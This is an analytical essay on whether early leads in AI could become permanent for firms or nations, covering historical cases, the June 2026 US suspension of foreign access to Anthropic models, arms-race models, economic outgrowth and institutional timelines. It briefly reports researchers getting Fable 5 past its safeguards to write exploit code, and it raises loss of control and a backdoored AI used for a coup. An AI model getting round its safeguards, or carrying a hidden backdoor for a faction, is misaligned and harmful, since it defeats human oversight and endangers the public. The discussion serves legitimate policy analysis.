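In the late 1980s, Japanese companies made roughly three quarters of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. According to Arthur's model, their enormous manufacturing experience should have protected them. But computer makers could easily replace one company's chips with another's, and Samsung could buy much of the same equipment. Samsung kept investing when prices were low and became the largest producer in the early 1990s. Elpida, the last large Japanese maker of DRAM, went bankrupt in 2012.

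TSMC's customers cannot move so easily, because they design each processor for a particular manufacturing process. TSMC also learns from filling very large orders, which raises the share of its chips that work, and it spends its profits on factories that few others can afford. Still, TSMC took the lead from Intel, which had held it for decades and had ample money and experience. TSMC has led for only about eight years, so its lead has not yet passed the ten-year test.

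Nokia was the world's largest maker of phones for more than a decade, but it lost that position after Apple and Google turned the phone into a small computer that ran software from thousands of developers. Nokia's experience and shops were of little help in selling the new product, and in 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

Web search is the closest parallel to AI models, and one of its early leaders lost its users while a later one kept them. Users abandoned AltaVista within a few years because trying Google was easy and free. Leaving Google has been just as easy since then, yet most users have stayed. Google learned from billions of searches, earned enough from advertising to keep improving, and paid phone and browser makers to make it their default search engine. By the time competitors had good search engines, the remaining differences in quality were too small for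 most people to notice.

AI models still resemble search in the 1990s, with easy switching and improvements that users notice. If progress slows around 2030, they could become more like search in the 2010s, when habit and default settings mattered more than quality. The companies with the most customers at that point would have a better chance of keeping them than today's leaders do. The chips that run these models are already closer to TSMC's case.

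### National advantage through wide use

Countries may depend less than companies on who sells the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve work in many industries. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits.

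Ding's *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* compares the two theories in three periods: Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He finds that the decisive advantage was the ability to train many ordinary engineers to use the new technology. Japan's experience fits this view, because it led in memory chips, an important new industry, without overtaking the American economy. But three cases are a small sample, and the countries also differed in population, resources and the wars they fought.

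If Ding is right, having the best model in 2030 will have little effect on which countries lead in the long run, and a middle power could do well with foreign or open-weight models. But national positions could still become fixed later, because a country that trains its engineers and reorganises its companies sooner may stay ahead for decades. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume. That casts some doubt on Anthropic's second scenario, in which faster adoption helps China make up for weaker models.

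In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. They expect transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and advise governments to promote wide use and make society more resilient.

The evidence on adoption supports them only in part. Purchases of AI are growing quickly. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, compared with about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. But $100,000 is less than a company of that size spends on one engineer, so the figure doesn't show that AI has changed how the company works. The latest annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic total about $130 billion, or roughly a tenth of one per cent of world output. In the Zapier poll, 27% of executives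 said that they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all of their operations, but it is unclear what they meant.

Electricity spread slowly because it needed power lines, motors and new factories. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply about half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. AI could spread much faster because it reaches people through computers and networks they already have. It might also help companies reorganise, for example by rewriting old software. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens also argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

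If AI spread four times as fast as electric motors did from 1882 to 1920, it would reach the same level of adoption in nine and a half years instead of 38. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that would be mid-2032. Even at that speed, much of the competition to use AI well would still be open in 2030.

Governments might have less time to influence which foreign AI systems their economies come to depend on. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a 2026 memo written with the Carnegie Endowment, says that American leadership in frontier AI gives Washington a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how the technology spreads. Other countries can choose among several suppliers if open models remain good enough for most purposes. But if frontier models pull far ahead of open ones, the United States would gain much more influence over countries that had built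 their public services and industries on American systems.

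## Whether a state could make a temporary lead permanent

Influence over dependent countries lasts only until they find a replacement. In the strongest version of the claim, a leading state prevents them from finding one. It might withhold its models, disable its rivals' AI programmes, or grow so fast that its economy becomes far larger than any other. The United States briefly tried withholding models in June 2026.

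### Withholding the best models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the American and British governments and about 50 mostly American organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that Australian agencies joined, and that NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and organisations in France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea reportedly did too. Anthropic, an American company, could now withdraw one of the best tools these countries had for protecting their power grids and hospitals.

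A week later Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order did not cover its other models.

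Until then, American export controls had covered the chips and tools behind AI but not access to AI itself, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out. Controls on access can greatly affect ordinary businesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company that lets a foreign employee use a controlled model, even through an internal tool, may count as exporting it.

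The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreign hackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

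On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the administration's caution to fears of misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, OpenAI had agreed to this as a short-term step and said it should not become the "long-term default". The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI received permission for a full release after further government tests.

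| Model and users | Restricted from | Available from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, approved American institutions | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Fable 5, general public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, general public | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

Foreign users had no say in these decisions. The government needed only a letter, which took effect the same evening, and when the government restored Mythos 5, American institutions got it first. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a continuing risk that the government could switch the models off again. It could probably do so with less disruption to Americans, because companies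 now have a reason to verify their users' nationality in advance.

Nineteen days without a model did not change any country's position. A ban could fix positions only if it lasted for years, covered every developer with comparable models, and left foreigners without good substitutes. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If followers kept up their recent pace, a permanent ban would leave foreigners using models several months to a year behind American ones. It would also deprive American developers of foreign revenue and send their foreign customers to Chinese competitors.

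A ban would harm foreign developers more once AI did most AI research, because they would lose help with their research as well as a product.

### Disabling rivals

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority so great that its holder could defeat every opponent with little harm to itself. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, would confer such an advantage. Ordinary military superiority ends when a rival builds something better. On this view, the first state with superintelligence could make its lead permanent by forcing all other AI programmes to stop, perhaps by threat alone.

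*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) turns this idea into a forecast. It assumes that states agree on no limits to AI development and that access to AI outweighs every other source of power. It also assumes that once AI has automated most AI research, whoever has the best AI improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. On these assumptions, governments back a race to superintelligence that ends in one of three ways:

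1. One state gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
2. Humans lose control of the AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power over events.
3. A state that is falling behind attacks first and starts a war between great powers.

The third outcome depends on what the trailing state can predict or observe. If progress is predictable, or the leader's programme is visible from outside, the trailing state will at some point realise that it faces total defeat if it waits. A war at that point would be terrible, but the trailing state would have a better chance in it than in a later one.

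*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that middle powers have poor prospects. They could ally with a superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", but the patron would then have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. Even if it did, the middle power would have no defence against anything the patron later chose to do.

The assumption that the leader's advantage can only grow is doubtful, because a follower with similar chips, staff and ideas also speeds up, and measurements published by November 2026 do not show that research feedback can sustain itself. The forecast also depends on AI automating AI research. If AI levels off before then, no single factor decides the outcome, although weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence or deprive middle powers of much of their diplomatic influence.

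States might also agree to stop developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a mutual moratorium can be in each state's interest if losing control would be harmful enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would gain 100 points if it alone built superintelligence and kept control of it, but has a 20% chance of losing control. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × C, where C is the harm from losing control. If C exceeds 400, the state does better by stopping, provided its rival stops too. If the rival carries on, the state still faces much of the danger, so it needs a way to verify that the rival has stopped.

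Even a state with much better AI would have to survive its opponent's retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which depends on several demanding technical conditions. Suppose the opponent has 500 nuclear warheads. If a first strike and missile defences together stopped 99% of them, five would still get through and could destroy five cities, a loss almost no government would accept. To expect fewer than one to get through, the attacker would have to stop more than 99.8%. It would need to find submarines and mobile launchers, disable most of them at nearly the same moment and shoot down the missiles fired by the rest, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation against the real opponent.

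Superhuman planning would help, but the attacker would also need sensors and interceptors, which take years to build and rivals might notice. Deterrence therefore makes this route unlikely to succeed between the United States and China within a few years of 2030. Deterrence gives much less protection to a country without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that has them.

Rivals can also act before the lead becomes decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks on AI programmes, or the threat of them, could stop a leader from rushing ahead, though it concedes that AI might improve cyber defences enough to prevent this. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the United States could avoid being attacked in a race to superintelligence only by hiding how far ahead it was or by being so close to China that China still expected to win. In the second case, the United States would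 not have the lead that was supposed to buy time for safety. Moving all the work to a few secure sites would reduce leaks but make the project easier to destroy in a single strike.

Role-playing exercises offer some support for the fear of war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players whose states were behind often started a conflict near the end of the game to prevent a rival's permanent dominance. Players do not have to live with the consequences of a war, so real governments would probably be more cautious. But even if a decisive advantage were impossible to achieve, a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain one might attack.

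The winner would also have to keep control of its own system. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the rapid progress that could produce a decisive lead also makes losing control more likely. Amadori and colleagues add that whoever controls the AI, perhaps an engineer who has hidden a backdoor in it, could stage a "snap coup" against the government that paid for it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

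The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with such a weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than any lag researchers have measured between today's leading AI developers.

The United States tried to control access to nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it stopped sharing nuclear information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, but Britain tested its own in 1952. Also in 1946, the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous nuclear activities, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the Americans were still armed.

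The monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet behaviour either. Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. These were too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by occupying western Europe. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government did not adopt the idea.

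The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them the American plutonium bomb design, and their first bomb closely copied it. *The Manhattan Trap* cites these leaks as a warning that an American superintelligence project might help adversaries build their own.

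The United States did not turn its lead in atomic weapons into lasting control, even though it had just won a world war and produced a very large share of the world's industrial output. A lead in AI might be easier to keep, because AI may speed up AI research, whereas an atomic bomb does not help its owner design the next one. Disabling a rival's data centres would also kill far fewer people than bombing its cities, which could make the decision to attack easier. But an AI lead might also be easier to lose through theft. The Soviet Union needed uranium and reactors as well as stolen designs, while a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model and needs only chips to run it.

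The nuclear powers had more success when they worked together to keep others out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Four other countries have nuclear weapons today. This history supports the weaker version of the claim, in which a group of leaders admits no new members. But the arrangement took 25 years to put in place, the superpowers had to cooperate, and most other countries agreed to it, often under an ally's protection.

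### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, a country that starts first pulls further ahead, even if the others follow the same path later.

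Economic growth might accelerate because AI could do people's work. Davidson explained in the 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that over most of the last 10,000 years, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and raised output again. This process weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restart it, since a richer economy can build more of them. Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would double in about 2.6 years.

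The table shows an invented example in which the economy's first doubling takes eight years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower does exactly what the leader did one year earlier.

| Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 51% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 52% |
| 12 | 4 | 3.4 | 54% |
| 14 | 8 | 5.7 | 59% |
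| 15 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 15.5 | 32 | 11.3 | 74% |
| 15.75 | 64 | 13.5 | 83% |

The leader's share would stay at 52% with steady growth. If growth accelerated, the share would pass 99% after 11 doublings, but the last doubling would take less than three days. No one can double the number of factories and power stations in three days, so growth would slow long before then. A follower could catch up if its own growth was still accelerating when the leader's slowed.

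Forethought also draws a comparison with the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. It says a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. That figure is roughly right if American output grows eightfold relative to the combined output of all other countries, which would raise the American share from about 25% to 8/(8 + 3), or 73%. The share itself could not rise eightfold from 25%. Forethought thinks China could also exceed half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

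The argument works only if the leader produces more than half of world output. Otherwise the rest of the world, by trading and exchanging technology, would form the larger economy. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could outgrow everyone else as a trading bloc. Their advantage would depend on their remaining allies.

The British example also weakens the case for permanence, because the United States overtook Britain before the First World War. Steam engines and factories spread to countries with more people and resources, and the same could happen with AI. If a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, it reaches half of world output in about 5 years and 99% in about 25. If the technology spreads and the rest of the world grows by 20%, reaching those shares would take about 14 and 71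 years. Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it tried hard. It would have to restrict trade and the exchange of technology, even though its own companies benefit from both. Factories that American companies built in Germany, for example, would add to German output, and Germany could tax them.

One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks the leader would have an easier time because, once AI did all the research, no employees would know the secrets, so none could leak them or take them to a rival. The commenter believes even a small country could then outgrow the rest with a lead of years, or perhaps months, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Both are serious risks for a small country that imports its chips and machinery.

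Resources in space might make a lead last longer. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could become far larger economically than all others. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of those resources. If it could not, Forethought argues, expansion into space could preserve dominance but not create it. Forethought considers it less likely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world.

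All of this would happen after AGI, and the evidence for AGI across the economy by 2030 is weak. Economic growth is therefore very unlikely to have fixed any country's position by then. At most, the order in which countries' growth begins to accelerate might be settled.

### What other countries could withhold

A state that tries to exclude others also exposes itself to retaliation. The Netherlands has the clearest means of pressure because ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. If the Netherlands stopped exports, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, and American data centres would keep running. The computing power available to American companies would grow more slowly over the following years, though factories that needed spare parts or servicing would be affected sooner. The US government, by contrast, caused foreign users to lose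 access to two models within hours. A small country threatening to withhold a critical export would have to endure the American response long before its own measure had its full effect. The Netherlands would also need cooperation from others, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in California and buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.

China has shown that control of materials can work faster. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. Within weeks, it reached a truce with the United States. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States, the leading state in AI, therefore gave up part of a technology restriction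 in exchange for supplies it could not quickly replace.

Such pressure weakens if the other side has time to adapt. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed some substitutes at home, and their chip production did not stop. Japan withdrew the restrictions in 2023. China's long effort to build its own chipmaking machines shows that replacing ASML's would take much longer, but AI might eventually speed up the work.

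Foreign customers also give other governments influence, because developers need their money to pay for chips. The European Union could restrict American companies' access to its market, though European businesses would lose those companies' services. This threat is strong while AI companies depend on outside investors, but it would weaken if automated domestic industry made the leading state rich enough to ignore foreign sales.

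Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres when power is short in the United States. The host country can tax a data centre, limit its power or, in a crisis, seize it. However, the foreign owner can disable the software remotely, and the chips lose their value within a few years and need replacing.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could combine their advantages in an alliance, because together they control so many steps of chipmaking that no country could expand its computing power quickly without them. But South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States for military protection, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. Their combined influence could most credibly deter Washington from imposing a lasting ban on access. It would do little to stop a state that could already disable its rivals.

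### One threshold or many

All three routes would be easier if AI crossed a single threshold beyond which its owner could do everything better than anyone else. Segal writes that many leaders of frontier companies expect continued scaling to work, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years and transform geopolitics. In his view, the effect on the balance of power depends on the path the technology takes. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes disagreement about whether AI will reach superintelligence or improve more slowly and unevenly, and a separate disagreement about how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. Even superintelligence would give a state only a temporary lead if others could quickly reproduce it.

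So far, AI seems to pass a separate threshold in each field. It became very good at finding software flaws while it was still poor at physical work and at choosing its own research questions. A state can therefore be far ahead in one field and level with its rivals in another, and those rivals can catch up at a different time in each field.

Some advantages also shrink as defenders respond. By June 2026, the organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Each flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, so a state keeps a cyber lead only while it finds new flaws faster than others fix them. Anthropic hopes defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage, though it says checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

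A gradual improvement in AI can have a sudden effect. For example, a state that can track 90% of an opponent's missile submarines might undermine the opponent's deterrent only when it can track the rest. A state could also use a temporary cyber lead to steal a rival's designs or damage its chip factories. If no general level of AI capability makes a lead permanent, a state could stay dominant only by gaining such advantages repeatedly, in several fields, before its rivals repaired the damage or found something to withhold in return.

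## How long institutions need and when they would have to decide

The latest useful date for a decision, D, is the date when positions become fixed, F, minus the preparation time, P:

D = F − P

The table gives D for three possible fixing dates, each on 1 January, and compares it with December 2026.

| Positions fixed in | One year of preparation | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | January 2027: due now | January 2025: too late | January 2023: too late |
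| 2030 | January 2029: two years left | January 2027: due now | January 2025: too late |
| 2035 | January 2034: seven years left | January 2032: five years left | January 2030: three years left |

If positions become fixed in 2028, only measures that take a year or less are still useful. If they become fixed in 2030, anything that takes three years has to start now, and a five-year project should have started in early 2025. If they become fixed in 2035, none of these decisions is urgent yet. Cutting preparation time by two years helps as much as positions becoming fixed two years later, and a government has more control over its own procedures than over the pace of AI.

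D is the last possible date. A data centre that opened in December 2029 would have no time to train a model or win customers before January 2030. Projects also run late. If a government expected a project to take three years, wanted one year of operation before 2030 and allowed six months for delays, it would have had to decide by July 2025.

### How long laws, buildings and treaties take

| Measure | Started | Took effect | Time |
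|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement of rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 (planned) | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
| European AI gigafactories | February 2025 | mid to late 2028 (expected) | about 3½ to 4 years |
| TSMC's first factory in Arizona | May 2020 | late 2024 | about 4½ years |
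| TSMC's first factory in Japan | November 2021 | December 2024 | about 3 years |
| Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, took more than three years to become law and then gave companies and regulators time to prepare. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Member states and the European Parliament added them in 2022 and 2023, so those rules took between three and four years.

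The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards were not ready, so the EU passed a second law to postpone the duties. The Commission proposed that law in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. The EU can therefore legislate quickly when a law doesn't require anyone to build, learn or pay for anything new.

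Most of the time spent so far on the gigafactories, large AI data centres with partly public funding, has gone to steps before construction. The European Commission announced them in February 2025. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the programme, first needed a wider legal mandate. According to the Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), that mandate took effect in January 2026. EuroHPC JU had planned to invite bids in "February 2026 or later" and did so on 30 July.

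Bids to build the EU's AI gigafactories were first due on 12 November. Nobody had submitted one by late October, and Brussels postponed the deadline to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The EU and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time to support the sites, so each state has to fund its share from its own budget. In November EuroHPC JU gave one group of projects until 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures. The other group, which includes Spain's bid, now has until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

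The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* reports that the sites should start operating within 18 months of signing their contracts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that the first will open around mid-2028. To meet that date, a site that needed all 18 months would need a signed contract by the end of December 2026, while bids are still arriving. With a contract signed in mid-2027, it would open at the end of 2028, and almost two and a half of the nearly four years leading up to the opening would have passed before anyone signed a contract.

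The money is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the amount committed at about €1 billion. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's unnamed sources, says the other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not agreed. The second phase, which would multiply each site's chip capacity by 2.5 to 3, also depends on that budget.

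Fakti.bg's account also suggests that weak demand for training capacity is a more basic problem. Few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, yet the rules reserve half of each site's capacity for training. Industry experts put training at about 30% of current demand. If they are right, the EU could open every site on time and still have reserved too much capacity for training.

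Private data centres face fewer of these steps but still need permits and power. The official in Europe 2031 recommends cutting permitting from two years to three months. If construction takes one to two years, a project that must open by January 2030 has to start the permit process between January 2026 and January 2027 if permits take two years, or between October 2027 and October 2028 if they take three months.

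Faster permits help only if the site has electricity. In established centres such as Frankfurt and Amsterdam, developers have faced waits of seven to ten years for a large grid connection. With waits that long, a new applicant would not be connected by 2030. Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines at Colossus, or by reusing an existing connection, which is why *Europe 2031* suggests converting closed power stations.

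Chip factories take longer, and a government's decision may not produce one at all. TSMC built its first Japanese factory in about three years, with crews working around the clock, but it makes older kinds of chip. Its more advanced factory in Arizona took about four and a half years. Intel announced a factory in the German city of Magdeburg in March 2022, with almost €10 billion of promised subsidies, and cancelled it in July 2025, after the project had used up more than three years of the time Europe had to decide.

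Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 and stalled over inspections, because instruments outside a country could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators reached agreement in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which limited the ban to tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. An agreement to limit AI training would face a problem more like that of verifying a ban on underground tests, since a data centre can look much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing.

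Emergencies can shorten these times. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas in under ten months. Parliament suspended some environmental assessments, and the operator chartered an existing ship instead of building a plant on land. A government could speed up data centre construction by suspending procedures, but it would still have to compete with other customers for chips and transformers.

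### What governments did quickly in 2026

By June the US president had signed an executive order on the most capable new models, without needing a vote in Congress. As Europe 2031 describes it, the order asks developers to let the government screen these models for cyber risks. The government can have exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days before release and influence which "trusted partners" receive it first. The same month, the order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models took effect within hours.

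American states have been slower than the president but much faster than the EU. Legislators introduced California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California's legislators had less to argue about because SB 53 left out the compulsory outside audits that were in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

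In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit between their presidents. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The dialogue does not commit either country to limit its AI development or admit inspectors, though it could prepare for an agreement that does.

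These measures were fast because few people had to agree to them, and they either used existing powers or imposed no binding duties. They also required little public money and no construction. The state laws are binding, but they regulate developers' behavior and do not give anyone more chips, electricity or trained staff. None of the measures would help a country that is behind catch up.

The executive order could still affect competitive positions, because it lets Washington decide who gets a new model first. Washington can wait until the last moment to exclude a country, but that country would need years to build a substitute, so it would have to decide whether to build one before knowing if it will be excluded.

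### Four kinds of decision

The table subtracts the preparation times above from a fixing date of January 2030. Negotiations over access have no comparable record, so their preparation time is an assumed one to six months.

| Decision | Preparation time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | 15 months to 4 years | January 2026 to October 2028 |
| Building a chip factory | 3 to 4½ years | mid-2025 to January 2027 |
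| Writing rules | 8 months to more than 5 years | late 2024 to May 2029 |
| Negotiating access | 1 to 6 months | July to December 2029 |
| Making an international agreement | weeks to 5 years | January 2025 to late 2029 |

The deadlines for building are the least flexible. A country that waits needs a larger share of the world's new chips to reach the same position. Noetra, a Japanese venture already under way with the backing of 44 companies and organisations, plans one general model around fiscal year 2028 and another for robots around 2030. Brookings presents the venture as a starting point for cooperation between middle powers, but its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips would depend on American export policy.

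Governments can sometimes avoid waiting for new money by changing what they buy. Brookings notes that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money planned for the gigafactories over their whole development. Binding orders would give suppliers revenue to borrow against without a new EU tax or joint debt. World trade rules and EU procurement law limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, though both allow exceptions for security.

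Legislators can pass or amend rules after 2030, but their effective deadline is earlier if the companies concerned stop needing the market before then. The AI Act assumes that American providers want European customers, Juijn told Science|Business, but if compute becomes very scarce, they can sell all they have elsewhere. A rule that Europe adopts while providers want to expand there therefore has more effect than the same rule adopted during a shortage. This doesn't hold if compute stays plentiful or providers still need Europe's revenue.

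Negotiating access takes little preparation in theory, but the supplier decides when negotiation is possible and can end it without warning. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips. It put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers. Most of the rules were due to apply in May, so governments had about four months to seek better terms, but Leicht finds in *The Awareness Gap* that leaders in the affected countries paid the framework little attention.

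The United Arab Emirates had money for chips and energy to run them, and it negotiated an export deal that the framework would have forbidden. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, partly to make that deal possible. Leicht calls it the only semi-public success of this kind by a middle power at the time he wrote. Few countries have the Emirates' combination of capital and spare energy, so others may not have been able to do the same, but the case shows that a country has to know what it wants before it gets the chance to bargain.

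Getting leaders to that point takes time too. Leicht reports that visits by the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers more suspicious, because the visitors have something to sell. Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which took a year. If the EU commissioned a similar one in January 2027 and waited for it before deciding anything, measures that need three years would take effect in 2031. The delay would be much shorter if work on permits and power went ahead while the report was being written.

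Joining some agreements can also prevent a country from joining others later. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, in late June 2026 after initial French opposition. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar Pax Silica members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If Washington adopted that policy, middle powers would have to choose between Pax Silica and their own coalition earlier than their own timetable requires.

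A coalition also has to be able to act after its members sign. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Signing a declaration like Gaia-X's would be quick, but any estimate of preparation time should include the time it takes to deliver a service.

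### Was summer 2026 Europe's last chance?

*Europe 2031* gives a range of dates, from 2025 to 2027, for Europe's last chance to change course, although some reports say it names summer 2026. In the chapter set in August 2026, the French, German and EU leaders feel that if Europe's course is to change, "it must be turned now". In 2029 the official says that the window closed "some time between 2025 and 2027". The epilogue adds that Europe could still have changed course "even in 2026". These are the judgments of fictional people looking back.

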